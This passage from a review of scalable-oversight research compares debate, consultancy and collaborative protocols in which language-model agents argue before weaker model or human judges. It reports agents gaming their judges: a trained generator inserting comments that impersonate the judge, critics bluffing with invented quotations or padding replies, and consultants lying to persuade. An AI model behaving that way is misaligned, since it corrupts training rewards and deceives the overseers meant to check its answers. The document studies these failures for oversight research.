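Chen and colleagues conclude that the judge's error is no larger in collaborative debate than in consensus-seeking debate, and no larger in consensus-seeking debate than in competitive debate. With competitive debate, the judge is not guaranteed to do better than a judge who sees only the initial answers.

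The argument about competitive debate treats it as cheap talk, in which agents can send any message without penalty, whether or not it is true. The verdict depends on X₀ and the messages, so the agents face the same game when the answer is yes as when it is no. An equilibrium therefore exists, called a babbling equilibrium, in which they say the same things in both cases and the judge learns nothing. Agents that seek consensus may exchange some useful information, but they discard their disagreements, and removing part of a transcript can't make it more informative.

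The ranking depends heavily on the definitions. Chen and colleagues judge competitive debate by its worst equilibrium, but consensus-seeking and collaborative agents by their best. Consensus-seeking agents also have an uninformative equilibrium, because they earn the full payoff by agreeing on "yes" every time. Collaborative agents are informative by definition, because their payoff is information about Y. That payoff also has OCEAN's problem, since calculating it requires knowing how the messages relate to the true answer.

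The cheap-talk assumption also excludes the kind of evidence agents reveal in the image games, where an agent can't show a blank cell if the image has ink there. The messages available to the agent depend on the truth, so the two games are no longer the same. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that competitive debate can have informative equilibria, and they cite experiments, including those by Kenton and colleagues, as cases where debaters apparently reached one.

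### Prompts in place of payoffs

The experiments used existing language models with different prompts rather than training agents on any of these payoffs. The collaborative prompt still assigns each agent an answer to defend, but it describes the task as "collaborative truth-seeking with adversarial robustness". It instructs the agent to propose a few decisive tests and apply them to both sides, adopt valid points from its opponent, and name a weakness in its own argument. A program checks that every quotation matches the source.

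The agents had to decide whether another model's response contained an error. The responses came from three tasks: writing mathematical problems to a specification, checking claims against evidence and deciding whether a question can be answered. Each task had 140 examples for GPT-4's responses. One of the agents' models also served as the judge, so the judge was not generally weaker than the agents.

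Chen and colleagues measured success with the F2 score, which combines precision (the share of alleged errors that are real) with recall (the share of real errors found). It gives more weight to recall:

F2 = 5 × precision × recall / (4 × precision + recall)

The table shows average F2 scores over ten runs, multiplied by 100. The first model in each pair was also the judge.

| Agents | Stronger agent alone | Competitive | Consensus-seeking | Collaborative |
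|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini, Llama 3.1 | 81.0 | 62.1 | 82.1 | 83.5 |
| Llama 3.1, GPT-4o-mini | 81.0 | 71.0 | 82.4 | 83.1 |
| GPT-4o-mini, Mistral Small | 81.0 | 42.9 | 76.9 | 79.4 |
| Llama 3.1, Mistral Small | 77.3 | 60.8 | 77.2 | 79.8 |

Collaborative debate beats competitive debate by 12 to 37 points, but it beats the stronger agent alone by at most 2.6 points. With GPT-4o-mini and the weaker Mistral Small, it does worse than the stronger agent alone.

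The F2 score makes these results hard to interpret because it strongly rewards reporting errors. About 62% of the responses contained an error, so a rule that called every response faulty would have a precision of 0.62 and a recall of 1. Its F2 score would be about 89, higher than any average in the table, even though the rule would be useless. Competitive debate had low recall, which means that the judge often accepted faulty responses. That is a serious failure for a system meant to catch errors, but the gap in F2 scores doesn't show how much better collaborative debate was at telling good responses from bad ones.

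The transcripts show the agents' behaviour more directly. Competitive agents misrepresented the task's requirements and made overconfident claims, such as calling a response "fundamentally flawed" without good reason. Consensus-seeking agents repeated each other. Where the agents initially disagreed about a response, an independent rater found that collaborative debate had the largest share of supported claims and competitive debate had the largest share of contradicted ones. When consensus-seeking agents resolved a disagreement, the outcome depended little on which of them had been right.

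The benefit of collaboration depended on having two different models. When GPT-4o-mini argued with a copy of itself, the collaborative score averaged 80.9, compared with 82.2 for the model alone. With Mistral-7B, a much weaker model, as the judge, the collaborative score fell to 74.4. This last test most resembles scalable oversight, and the judge would have scored higher by adopting the agent's first answer.

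### Agents that may change their minds

Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, removed the assigned positions altogether. Their protocol borrows from mediation, in which a third party helps people settle a dispute themselves:

- Two agents answer a question independently and explain their reasoning.
- Each agent reads the other's reasoning, lists the specific points on which they conflict and states who has the stronger argument on each. Jiang and colleagues call such a point a crux.
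- Each agent keeps its answer or adopts the other's, and explains its reasoning again.
- The exchange ends when the agents agree, or after five turns.
- The judge reads the final positions and chooses an answer. It may reject one on which the agents agree.

An exchange can end in agreement on the truth, in continued disagreement or in an "agreement trap", where both agents adopt the wrong answer. If the judge accepts every agreed answer, its accuracy is approximately

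P(agreement on the truth) + P(continued disagreement) × q

where q is the judge's chance of picking the right one of two conflicting answers. In a debate, the agents never change sides, so everything depends on q, which is close to one half for a very weak judge. Disagreement resolution is better for such a judge if the agents reach the truth often enough.

Jiang and colleagues prove that both agents are likely to end with the right answer if their confidence is well calibrated. An agent's score is the average squared difference between its confidence and the outcome, which is 1 if its answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. If β is the larger of the two agents' scores, both agents end with the right answer with a probability of at least 1 − 8β. This bound exceeds one half only if β is below 0.0625. The experiment couldn't meet this condition because it converted "high" confidence to 0.75 and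 "low" to 0.25. Even an agent that was always right and always highly confident would score (1 − 0.75)², which is exactly 0.0625.

The measured scores were 0.07 to 0.14 when agents kept or adopted the right answer and 0.41 to 0.55 when they kept or adopted the wrong one. Jiang and colleagues conclude that the agents were better calibrated when they moved towards the truth, but an agent that always reported high confidence would show almost the same pattern, scoring 0.06 when right and 0.56 when wrong. The agents were apparently about as confident in their mistakes as in their correct answers, so a judge could learn little from their confidence about which answers were wrong.

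### Results on questions the judge cannot answer

The tests used 620 difficult multiple-choice questions from GPQA, SuperGPQA and Humanity's Last Exam. Jiang and colleagues kept only questions on which the two agents initially gave different answers, one of them correct. The judges, GPT-4o-mini and Gemma-3-4B, were shown the whole question but could rarely answer it correctly unaided. The agents' advantage over the judges was therefore in ability, rather than in access to information as in the experiments with hidden pixels.

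The table shows judge accuracy, averaged over the two judges and three collections. Under "separate arguments", each agent defended its own answer without seeing the other's, and the judge read both. This amounts to two open consultancies.

| Agents | Judge alone | Debate | Separate arguments | Disagreement resolution | Better agent alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 | 19.2% | 52.2% | 59.3% | 56.5% | 64.4% |
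| GLM-4.6, Kimi K2 Thinking | 19.9% | 46.3% | 54.6% | 67.6% | 64.9% |
| Average | 19.6% | 49.2% | 57.0% | 62.1% | 64.6% |

Disagreement resolution beat debate in 10 of 12 combinations of agents, judge and collection, and the difference was statistically significant in eight of them. But debate was a weak baseline. After five rounds of it, the judge was right about half the time, as a coin toss between the agents' two answers would have been. With GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, the judge did best when the agents didn't interact.

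Always trusting the better agent would have given 64.6%, slightly more than disagreement resolution. That strategy requires knowing which agent is better, and Jiang and colleagues removed this advantage in a second test by selecting questions so that each agent was initially right about half the time. Disagreement resolution then beat debate in 11 of 12 combinations, averaging about 59% against 42%, so it had done more than defer to the better agent.

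The judge contributed little to these results. The agents ended in agreement on at least 96% of the questions in each setting, and GPT-4o-mini accepted 605 of the 607 answers on which they agreed. The accuracy figures imply that more than 200 of those answers were wrong. In each of these cases, one agent had started with the right answer and abandoned it. On the questions from Humanity's Last Exam, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 led the two judges to the right answer only 38% of the time, although Claude alone had been right on 64%.

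Whether disagreement resolution beats debate depends on how strong the judge is. Jiang and colleagues added GPT-4 as a judge for GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 and ranked the three judges by how well they answered the questions unaided. Disagreement resolution led debate by an average of 6.3 points with the weakest judges and trailed it by 3.7 and 2.8 points with the two stronger groups. Jiang and colleagues suggest that stronger judges can learn from the conflict itself, which they don't see when the agents settle it among themselves.

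### Misleading rhetoric and unchallenged errors

One of their examples shows the drawback of not letting agents concede. The puzzle is to make 24 from 3, 3, 7 and 7, using each number once, and to identify an intermediate result. The solution is (3 + 3/7) × 7, so the answer is 3/7. In the debate, GPT-4o defended 6 for five rounds. It repeatedly proposed 3 × 7 + 3, which leaves out a 7, and finally asserted that this used all the numbers, a claim that a judge weaker at arithmetic might have believed. An agent allowed to concede could have stopped after seeing the correct solution.

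The same exchange also shows the value of an opponent. Claude Sonnet 4 counted the numbers, pointed out that one was missing and kept asking for a complete solution, and the judge chose 3/7. If both agents had started with 6, neither collaborative protocol would have examined the answer. Jiang and colleagues excluded questions on which the agents initially agreed. Chen and colleagues adopted the shared answer without a collaborative debate, although their competitive agents debated every question. Adding this shortcut to competitive debate improved its score but left it below collaborative debate, so the shortcut explains only part of collaboration's advantage.

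Skipping agreed answers saves time when agents make different mistakes. Chen and colleagues calculated that a judge who always sided with whichever agent was right would make 18% to 77% fewer errors than the better agent alone, depending on the pair and the task. All of that reduction would come from cases where the agents disagree, so the errors they share would remain. OCEAN's agents, for example, agreed on a wrong class for 44.5% of non-confounded CLEVR-Hans3 images. An agent assigned to oppose the common answer would at least have to look for evidence against it, such as a missing cylinder. It may still fail if it has learned the same shortcut, or if the judge can't understand its objection.

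Another reason to want an opponent is that an agent may be dishonest. Jiang and colleagues assume that their agents generally follow instructions and reason reliably, and argue that debate and disagreement resolution are similarly vulnerable if an agent is fundamentally dishonest. That comparison seems too favourable to disagreement resolution. An honest agent in a debate can keep objecting to a dishonest one until the end, whereas in disagreement resolution the dishonest agent can persuade the honest one to give way. The judge, who accepted almost every agreed answer in the experiment, then has no objection to consider.

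None of these studies trained the same agents under both kinds of payoff. OCEAN trained its agents to cooperate but had no version with opposed agents, and the language-model studies changed only the instructions. A model told to win may behave differently from one that has learned what wins from thousands of verdicts. Chen and colleagues propose training models on the collaborative payoff, rewarding each message for the information it adds about the true answer. Such training could start with questions that have known answers. The agents would then have to keep cooperating on questions that don't, as OCEAN's agents had to when the cubes were no longer grey.

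## Debate and consultancy with language models as judges

Language models are inexpensive judges, so experimenters can have them judge thousands of arguments. Experimenters can also make the judges weaker than the agents by choosing a smaller model or hiding part of the input. In 2024, Kenton and colleagues used language model judges to extend debate experiments beyond the single reading task that most earlier work had used. They took 128 questions from each of nine collections and reduced every question to two answers, one right and one wrong. The agents were copies of Gemini 1.5 Pro, and the judges ranged from Gemma 7B, a small open model, to Gemini 1.5 Pro itself.

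### Hidden texts and visible questions

In the three collections that tested reading, only the agents saw the source text, and a program checked their quotations against it. Five collections covered mathematics, logic, science and general knowledge, and the judge saw everything the agents saw. The last collection had questions about images, which the judge and the agents could all see.

Debate beat assigned consultancy in all three groups. A judge that answers without any agents is harder to beat. The table shows how debate compared with this baseline in the first two groups.

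| Judge | Reading questions, text hidden | Questions visible in full |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | no better | worse |
| GPT-3.5 | better | slightly better |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | better | no significant difference |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | better | worse |

Even on the reading questions, every judge did best when it could read the text itself. Debate helped on these questions mainly because quotations gave the judge evidence it lacked, much as revealed cells do in the image experiments. The right-hand column is closer to the setting of the complexity argument, where the judge lacks only computing power, and its gains were small or absent. Kenton and colleagues suspect that the judges' earlier training prepared them to answer questions directly rather than to weigh debates.

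More rounds of argument made no significant difference, nor did having each agent write four arguments and submit the most persuasive one. When the judge reasoned step by step before giving its verdict, its accuracy fell or stayed about the same.

### Consultants that must defend falsehoods

Debate's lead over assigned consultancy is easy to overrate. The consultant defends the wrong answer in half of the runs, so a judge that believes every consultant scores 50%, however capable the consultant is. In a debate, the judge always hears a case for the correct answer. *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms* says the result amounts to finding that hearing both sides is better than hearing only the wrong side half the time. Kenton and colleagues concede that this probably makes consultancy a weak baseline.

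Their results for open consultancy use the runs where the assigned answer matched the consultant's own. In the first version of the paper, a programming error caused these runs to be selected using the judge model's answers instead. The experimenters found the error after a reader pointed out that weak judges would have scored higher by trusting the consultant. In the corrected results, judges are more accurate under open consultancy than open debate on the reading questions. On the other questions, the strongest judge does about equally well under both, and weaker judges do better under consultancy.

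However, a judge can get such results by agreeing with everything. Suppose an agent answers 84 of 100 questions correctly. A judge that always agrees scores 84%, and the agent wins whether it is right or wrong. Then suppose an opponent joins, and the judge accepts 75 of the 84 right answers and rejects 8 of the 16 wrong ones. The judge's accuracy falls to 83%, but the agent now wins 89% of the time when it is right and only 50% when it is wrong.

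These numbers are invented, but they resemble the actual results. In open consultancy, right and wrong consultants convinced the judge about equally. In open debate, the judge rejected right answers somewhat more often and wrong answers much more often. Open debate would therefore be less likely to reinforce the agent's mistakes if used as a training signal.

Researchers still disagree about which baseline to use because each is useful. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* notes that a person deciding whether to accept one model's answer is already in a consultancy, and such a model usually chooses its own answer. Open consultancy is the natural comparison for that case. But its results depend heavily on how honest and accurate current models are, and oversight is supposed to work for models that are neither honest nor accurate.

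### Measuring whether truth pays

*A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms* proposes a measure that doesn't depend on how often the agent lies. The experimenter runs the protocol twice on each question, once with the agent defending the true answer and once with it defending the false one. The agent score difference is

ASD = log p₁ − log p₀

Here p₁ is the judge's probability for the true answer after the agent has defended it, and p₀ is the judge's probability for the false answer after the agent has defended that.

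Suppose p₁ is 0.8 and p₀ is 0.6. They add up to more than 1 because they come from separate runs. Their natural logarithms are −0.22 and −0.51, a difference of 0.29, so the agent gets a higher reward for telling the truth. Judge accuracy would not reveal this difference, because a judge that picks the likelier answer would side with the agent in both runs and score 50% in assigned consultancy.

The measure also detects a judge that always agrees with the agent. For that judge, both probabilities are 1 and the difference is 0, so the agent gains nothing from honesty. The judge's accuracy could still be high if the agent usually chooses to defend the right answer, as Claude 3.5 Sonnet did more than 90% of the time on a sample of school mathematics problems.

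A small trial compared several protocols on 100 such problems. GPT-4o-mini was the judge, and the agents were larger models, some with a calculator. The trial used squared errors instead of logarithms to avoid infinite scores, so scores could range from −2 to 2.

| Protocol | Agent score difference |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 1.24 |
| One argument, no questions from the judge | 1.23 |
| Consultancy, with questions from the judge | 0.28 to 0.37 |
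| Debate | 1.37 to 1.42 |

For the judge alone and for debates with simultaneous turns, these scores can be converted into the average probability the judge assigns to the truth. This is about 0.81 for the judge alone and 0.85 to 0.86 in debate, so the opponent's presence helps modestly.

*A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms* attributes consultancy's poor result to the conversation, which may give the consultant more chances to manipulate the judge. But the consultants were also told that their sole goal was to convince the judge and that it didn't matter whether their arguments were correct, while agents in the other protocols were told to look for a plausible reading of the question that would make their answer right. The trial cannot separate the effect of the conversation from that of these instructions. It also relies on models lying well on request, and a model that had learned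 to deceive might lie better.

### Judging a single proposed answer

In practice, an AI system usually proposes one answer, and someone has to decide whether it is correct. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, published in May 2026, tests this situation. A proposer solves a problem, and then a critic, which is another copy of the same model, says whether it agrees. The judge sees the whole problem and the proposed answer, and labels the answer correct or incorrect.

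The problems come from two sources. One is a collection of 976 programming problems, with hidden tests that determine whether a program works. The other is ARC-AGI-2, a set of 120 puzzles in which the solver works out a rule from examples of coloured grids and applies it to a new grid. A solution counts as correct only if every cell is right.

The proposer's answer is the same in every condition, and only the accompanying material changes:

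- **Answer only:** the judge reads no arguments.
- **Consultancy:** the judge also reads two speeches in which the proposer defends the answer.
- **Single critique:** the judge reads the answer and the critic's opening assessment.
- **Debate:** the judge reads speeches from both agents over two rounds.

In every pair of models, the agents' model solves more problems unaided than the judge does. The difference ranges from about 9 percentage points for two of the programming pairs to 50 for Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash on the puzzles.

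The next table gives judge accuracy followed by macro-F1, a score from 0 to 1 that weights the judge's performance on the two labels equally.

| Agents / judge | Task | Answer only | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro / Gemini 3 Flash | puzzles | 75.8%, 0.72 | 80.8%, 0.77 | 91.7%, 0.91 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 / Opus 4.5 | puzzles | 63.0%, 0.62 | 69.7%, 0.62 | 80.7%, 0.77 |
| Qwen3.5-122B / Qwen3.5-35B | programming | 78.3%, 0.66 | 80.5%, 0.69 | 87.9%, 0.83 |
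| gpt-oss-120B / gpt-oss-20B | programming | 83.3%, 0.79 | 81.9%, 0.78 | 83.1%, 0.79 |
| Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | programming | 74.9%, 0.73 | 76.4%, 0.74 | 77.6%, 0.74 |

Debate scored 0.14 to 0.16 higher than consultancy on macro-F1 for the first three pairs, with no detectable difference for the other two. More text or computation alone does not explain the advantage. On the programming problems, two independent consultants scored about the same as one for the larger Qwen pair and worse than one for the smaller pair.

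### Why agreement can look like accuracy

With Claude Opus, consultancy raised accuracy by almost seven points but did not improve macro-F1. The published error rates imply the following counts for 119 puzzles, of which the proposer answered 72 correctly and 47 incorrectly.

| The judge reads | Right answers accepted, of 72 | Wrong answers accepted, of 47 | Correct verdicts, of 119 |
|---|---|---|---|
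| answer only | 47 | 19 | 75 |
| consultancy | 69 | 33 | 83 |
| debate | 71 | 22 | 96 |

After reading the proposer's defence, the judge accepted 102 answers instead of 66, including 22 more right answers and 14 more wrong ones. Accuracy rose because most of the proposer's answers were right, so a judge that agrees with the proposer more often will usually be more accurate.

Macro-F1 weights both labels equally, so it penalizes poor performance on the rarer label more than accuracy does. For each label, F1 is 2c/(2c + e), where c is the number of times the judge used that label correctly and e is its total number of errors. Under consultancy, the judge made 36 errors. Its F1 was 138/174, or 0.79, for "correct" but only 28/64, or 0.44, for "incorrect", which gives a macro-F1 of 0.62.

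In an online discussion of the study, another debate researcher objected that F1 has a bias of its own, because it gives higher scores to judges that use both labels about equally often. A judge that guesses each label half the time can score higher than one that guesses "correct" 90% of the time. The experimenters accepted the point and recalculated their results with Youden's J, which is the share of right answers accepted minus the share of wrong answers accepted. A judge that guesses scores 0 on average, however often it chooses each label.

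For the counts above, J is 0.25 with the answer only, 0.26 with consultancy and 0.52 with debate. The consultant's defence made this judge more likely to accept an answer but barely improved its ability to tell right answers from wrong ones, while debate doubled that ability. The recalculation also confirmed debate's advantage over consultancy for the other two pairs that had benefited.

If the verdicts serve as rewards in training, accepting a wrong answer is worse than rejecting a right one, because it teaches the agent to repeat a mistake. For Opus, debate did not reduce this error. The judge accepted 22 wrong answers with debate and 19 when it saw the answer alone, and its gain came from accepting right answers it would otherwise have rejected. For the larger Qwen pair, debate reduced wrongly accepted answers from 17.0% of all verdicts to 8.7%, and for Gemini from 13.3% to 8.3%.

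### When a critic helps

For the three pairs that benefited, the critic classified answers better overall, by macro-F1, than the judge did when it read only the answer, and the judge checked the critic's objections. With Claude Opus, the critic was better at recognising right answers but endorsed more wrong ones than the judge did. One programming problem was to build a tree with n nodes whose subtree sizes add up to a given number. The proposed program rejected numbers below n, but the smallest possible total is 2n − 1. When the judge read only the answer, it worked through the examples in the problem statement and accepted the program. After the critic mentioned the true minimum, the judge tried a tree with three nodes and a total of 3, saw that the total has to be at least 5, and rejected the program.

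The gpt-oss judge handled a similar objection badly. The critic correctly warned that a program failed when n was 0. The judge wrongly replied that the program had a special case for 0, and accepted the program with a confidence of 0.99. The experimenters had Claude Opus label transcripts for this kind of behaviour, and no person checked the labels. In the transcripts where the gpt-oss judge reached the right verdict, it had done its own checking in 82% of consultancies but only 31% of debates. For the three judges that benefited, the figure for debates was at least 91%.

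Even the better judges may follow the critic too readily. On the programming problems, the judge in the larger Qwen pair had a recall of 0.88 when the critic was right and 0.47 when the critic was wrong. Problems that mislead the critic are probably harder in general, which explains some of the drop, but the experimenters suspect that the judge often just adopts the critic's verdict. All their pairs also come from the same model family, so a judge and critic may share blind spots.

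The critic in this study had no incentive to mislead. It was free to agree with the proposer, and both agents could read its reasons for taking a side. The researcher who had questioned F1 said that the setup sounded more like a "scaffolded grader" than adversarial debate, and the experimenters agreed that their agents were not truly opposed. Their results are therefore evidence that a capable second opinion helps a weak judge, but they do not show what happens when the critic is rewarded for winning.

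The speeches after the critic's opening added almost nothing. For the three pairs that benefited, debate and the single critique led to the same verdict in 94% to 99% of cases. With Claude Opus, the single critique cost about $0.76 per puzzle and the full debate $1.55.

The size of debate's advantage also depends on the judge and its instructions. The table shows macro-F1 on the programming problems, with Qwen3.5-122B as the agents throughout.

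| Judge and instructions | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-35B, original | 0.69 | 0.83 |
| Qwen3.5-35B, simpler | 0.77 | 0.85 |
| Qwen3.5-122B, original | 0.81 | 0.84 |
| Qwen3.5-122B, simpler | 0.82 | 0.84 |

The original instructions told the judge to distrust the proposer's defence and to find a failing input before rejecting a program. The smaller judge sometimes responded by inventing bugs in correct programs. Simpler instructions halved debate's lead, and using a judge as strong as the agents reduced it further, so that it is not statistically significant in the last row. Debate's own score hardly changed. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* therefore treats the smaller lead, about 0.07, as the more reliable estimate for this pair. However, simpler instructions lowered the gpt-oss judge's scores, so they are not always better.

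An update in June 2026 added mathematics problems, where the conclusion again depends on the choice of baseline. For the gpt-oss pair, the judge scored 0.75 with debate and 0.68 with consultancy, but it also scored 0.75 when it read only the answer. The proposer's defence had lowered the judge's score, and adding the critic only brought it back to 0.75.

Faulty labels can reverse the result. In earlier experiments on BigCodeBench, a collection of Python problems, judges accepted 90% of the programs that failed the benchmark's tests after a debate, and 30% after reading only the answer. The experimenters traced much of this to the benchmark. An automated review flagged 646 of its 1,140 problems for defects such as ambiguous instructions or tests that reject valid programs. In some of these cases, the agents correctly argued that a program met its specification and the judge agreed, but the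 verdict counted as an error because the test was faulty.

Debate can also mislead a judge that already knows most of the answers. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (October 2026), language models chose between two statements about little-known technologies before and after reading a debate between copies of Claude Opus 4.5. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, a drop that narrowly missed statistical significance. Panels of language models did not significantly improve on their members' initial accuracy.

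### A judge that cannot see the image

A judge that cannot see images needs much more help than one that is just a smaller model. In *Debating for Better Reasoning*, Adhikari and Lapata (2025) had a text-only judge answer questions about images. The agents were four open vision-language models with about 7 billion parameters each. The questions covered visual perception, university subjects and mathematics.

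Two agents debated only when they gave different answers, and each defended its own. The matching consultancies used the same questions, but a single agent defended its answer while the judge questioned it. The judge could also reject every proposed answer to a multiple-choice question.

The judge read each agent's description of the image along with its arguments. The descriptions are weaker evidence than the revealed pixels in the image games, because an agent can describe something that isn't there. The judge could check whether an agent's arguments made sense and matched its description, but could not check the description against the image. Adhikari and Lapata acknowledge that an eloquent agent with a false description could mislead the judge.

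The table shows accuracy on the questions where each agent disagreed with another.

| Who answers | Molmo-O | Molmo-D | LLaVA-OneVision | Qwen2.5-VL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent alone | 30.7% | 37.7% | 45.2% | 55.0% |
| Judge after consultancy | 46.5% | 51.7% | 55.3% | 59.9% |
| Judge after debate | 59.3% | 58.7% | 58.6% | 60.5% |

Debate's advantage over consultancy was largest for the weakest agent, as expected, since its opponent usually had a better answer. The advantage was only 0.6 points for Qwen2.5-VL, the strongest agent. For some pairs of very unequal agents, both protocols did worse than the stronger agent alone.

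The debate judge also had more information than the consultancy judge, with two descriptions of the image and two candidate answers instead of one of each. Its only weakness was that it could not see the image. It had 32 billion parameters and special training in reasoning, so it may have worked out some answers from the descriptions instead of relying on the arguments.

Adhikari and Lapata compared how often each agent convinced the judge with how often it was right. Most consultants convinced the judge much more often than they were right, whereas in debate the two rates were close. This is partly because two agents with different answers cannot both be right, or both convince the judge in the same debate, but they can both convince the judge in separate consultancies.

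The verdicts were still good enough to train on. Adhikari and Lapata used the judge's written reasoning, without labelled answers, to train LLaVA-1.5, a weaker model that had not taken part. On types of questions left out of its training, the model's average accuracy rose from 45.3% to 52.1% with reasoning from debates and fell to 43.4% with reasoning from consultancies.

### Training agents to win

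The agents in these experiments argued from prompts alone, with no training in persuading the judge. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (August 2026), Kenton and colleagues trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class to persuade a weaker, fixed judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, on competition-style mathematics problems. The judge could solve about 67% of the test problems itself. The trained model initially solved slightly fewer, but soon surpassed the judge.

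One model learned to act as both generator and critic. The generator wrote a solution, and the critic wrote a short reply. The judge then decided whether the final answer was correct, without seeing the true answer. The judge did this eight times for each solution, and the generator's reward was the share of verdicts in its favour. If six of the eight verdicts favoured the generator, it received 0.75 and the critic received 0.25.

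The baseline had no critic, which makes it a form of open consultancy with a single argument. A third version replaced the judge with an answer checker to show what training could achieve with true labels.

| Source of the reward | Best accuracy on test problems |
|---|---|
| Judge, no critic | 72.6% |
| Judge, with critic | 74.7% |
| True answers | 77.3% |

The critic closed 45% of the gap between the baseline and training on true answers. That is only about two points, and Kenton and colleagues consider what happened later in training more important. The generator's accuracy stayed near its peak with a critic, but without one it fell even as reward kept rising. This matters most for tasks without labels, where nobody can tell when accuracy has peaked and training should stop.

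The Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 for perfect verdicts and 0 for guessing, measured how well the judge told right answers from wrong ones. Without a critic, the coefficient fell steadily. The generator learned to insert comments that impersonated the judge or a critic, and by 30% of the way through training, about 90% of its solutions contained them. Meanwhile, the judge's reviews shrank from 3,000 words to 500. With a critic, the coefficient stayed stable for much longer, and the generator did not learn to impersonate the judge or critic.

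The comparison is not perfectly controlled. To keep training stable with two roles, the experimenters reduced the learning rate to a quarter, and only half of each batch trained the generator. Slower learning could delay both the discovery of tricks and the improvement in mathematics, but it would not readily explain the higher peak.

The critic could exploit the judge too. Without a word limit, its replies grew longer until it won almost every debate, because the judge favoured length. Limits of up to 150 words prevented this but left little room to explain a subtle error. Kenton and colleagues think critics will fool the judge unless the rules restrict them. They cite a similar experiment by Wells and colleagues in which the generator became more accurate while the critic learned to win with spurious objections.

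Opposed payoffs also discouraged the critic from agreeing. One version of its prompt asked it to confirm correct solutions, and early in training it often did. By the end it rarely conceded, because conceding brought no reward, and it instead pointed out skipped steps or quibbled over the wording of the problem. The critic in the May study could agree without penalty, so its agreement was informative in a way that a trained opponent's silence or objection may not be. When Kenton and colleagues allowed draws, preliminary results were no better than the baseline.

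Another experiment weakened the judge by turning off its private reasoning and limiting its verdict to fewer than 50 words. The critic then bluffed, inventing quotations and claiming that the generator had misread the problem. Letting the generator reply made the judge more reliable and the generator more accurate, even though the replies relied on capital letters and accusations. In preliminary tests with the stronger judge, replies had made no difference. Replies may therefore be worth including mainly when the judge cannot check an objection for itself.

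Kenton and colleagues also trained a critic with access to the true answers. It learned to label solutions accurately as right or wrong when that was its task, but it improved only slowly when they rewarded it for bringing the judge to the right verdict. They suspect that the judge's verdicts were too hard to change or too inconsistent for the critic to learn how to persuade it.

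## Studies with people as judges

A person judging an agent's case can confirm that the evidence is real, see how the prediction follows from it, and notice when the prediction is wrong. Only the third check protects against a bad decision. It is also the hardest to study, because the experimenter must know the right answer while the judge does not, and someone must argue well for the wrong answer.

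### A cat, a dog and one pixel each

Irving and colleagues first tried debate with people in 2018, on a prototype website they had built. Two debaters saw a photograph of a cat or a dog that the judge could not see. The debaters could write anything they liked and draw rectangles on the photograph, and the judge saw the rectangles on a blank background. Each debater could also reveal one pixel per debate, and these pixels were the only evidence that the debaters could not fake.

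A single pixel is almost no evidence of whether an animal is a cat, but it matters because a debater can threaten to reveal it. In one example, Alice honestly argues for a cat and says that the centre of a small rectangle is the cat's green eye. If Bob knows that the pixel there is another colour, he can reveal it and win. If he doesn't reveal it, the judge can take that as an admission that Alice is right about the colour.

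Bob then has to explain the green, so he says that the dog is playing in grass and that the green is a blade of it. Alice draws a thin rectangle around the spot and replies that if it were grass, there would also be green at the top or bottom of the rectangle. With each new lie, Bob commits himself to further claims about colours, until the two disagree about a particular pixel and he has no plausible answer left. Alice wins by revealing that pixel.

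The judge can therefore rely on many statements about the photograph after seeing one pixel, much as the judge in the prime-counting debate checked a single number. But the judge can do this only while Bob still has his pixel and notices the false statement, and only for statements that a pixel can settle. A pixel can show the colour of a point but not whether the point belongs to an eye, which the judge has to decide from the arguments.

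Irving and colleagues found it "extremely difficult to lie" in this game once the players knew how to play, and the honest debater usually won. They published no win rates and left formal experiments to future work. They also warned that success with cats and dogs might not carry over to questions the judge already has an opinion about. People tend to accept an argument more readily when they already believe its conclusion, so a dishonest agent could open with a falsehood that the judge believes.

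### Guessing what the classifier predicted

Teoh and colleagues surveyed people about OCEAN, their image classifier in which two agents share a payoff and take turns displaying objects. They compared its explanations with those of LIME, Grad-CAM, Gradient SHAP (which estimates how much each pixel contributed to the prediction), and Grad-CAM applied to a classifier that uses object slots.

Participants saw an explanation and guessed which of three classes the classifier had predicted, so a random guess would be right a third of the time. They then rated six statements about the method from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The last column gives the average rating for the statement that the explanation would help them identify errors or biases in the prediction.

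| Method | Correct guesses, flat shapes | Correct guesses, CLEVR-Hans7 | Average rating | Rating for finding errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OCEAN | 100% | 100% | 4.5 | 4.3 |
| LIME | 92% | 100% | 4.0 | 4.2 |
| Grad-CAM | 73% | 96% | 3.8 | 3.7 |
| Gradient SHAP | 65% | 100% | 3.4 | 3.2 |
| Grad-CAM on slots | 85% | 81% | 3.2 | 3.2 |

Teoh and colleagues do not report the number of participants, but the percentages all fit a group of 26 and could not have come from a smaller one. Each method explained one image from each dataset, and the images differed between methods, so some of the differences in results may come from the images. Teoh and colleagues also advise caution, because simple computer-generated scenes suit a method that displays whole objects.

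People in the survey could follow OCEAN's explanations to the classifier's conclusion. The survey doesn't show whether they could tell if that conclusion was right, because a guess counted as correct when it matched the predicted class, even if the true class was different. For example, in the misclassification that began with a small red cube, someone who guessed OCEAN's class from that cube would be scored as correct.

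A person who always guessed OCEAN's prediction and accepted it would be as accurate as OCEAN. To find out whether people can do better, an experimenter has to show them wrong predictions and ask whether they accept each one, as HIVE did for other explanation methods. The ratings in the last column of the table record only whether people expected to find errors, and there OCEAN led LIME by only 0.1.

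### Stories the judge has not read

The reading experiments of 2023 and 2024 tested directly whether people can recognise a false answer. Michael and colleagues used hard questions about science-fiction stories that were about 28,000 characters long on average. Each question had one right and one wrong answer. Only the agents had read the story. The website highlighted genuine quotations so the judge could tell which words came from the story, but anything else an agent wrote could be false.

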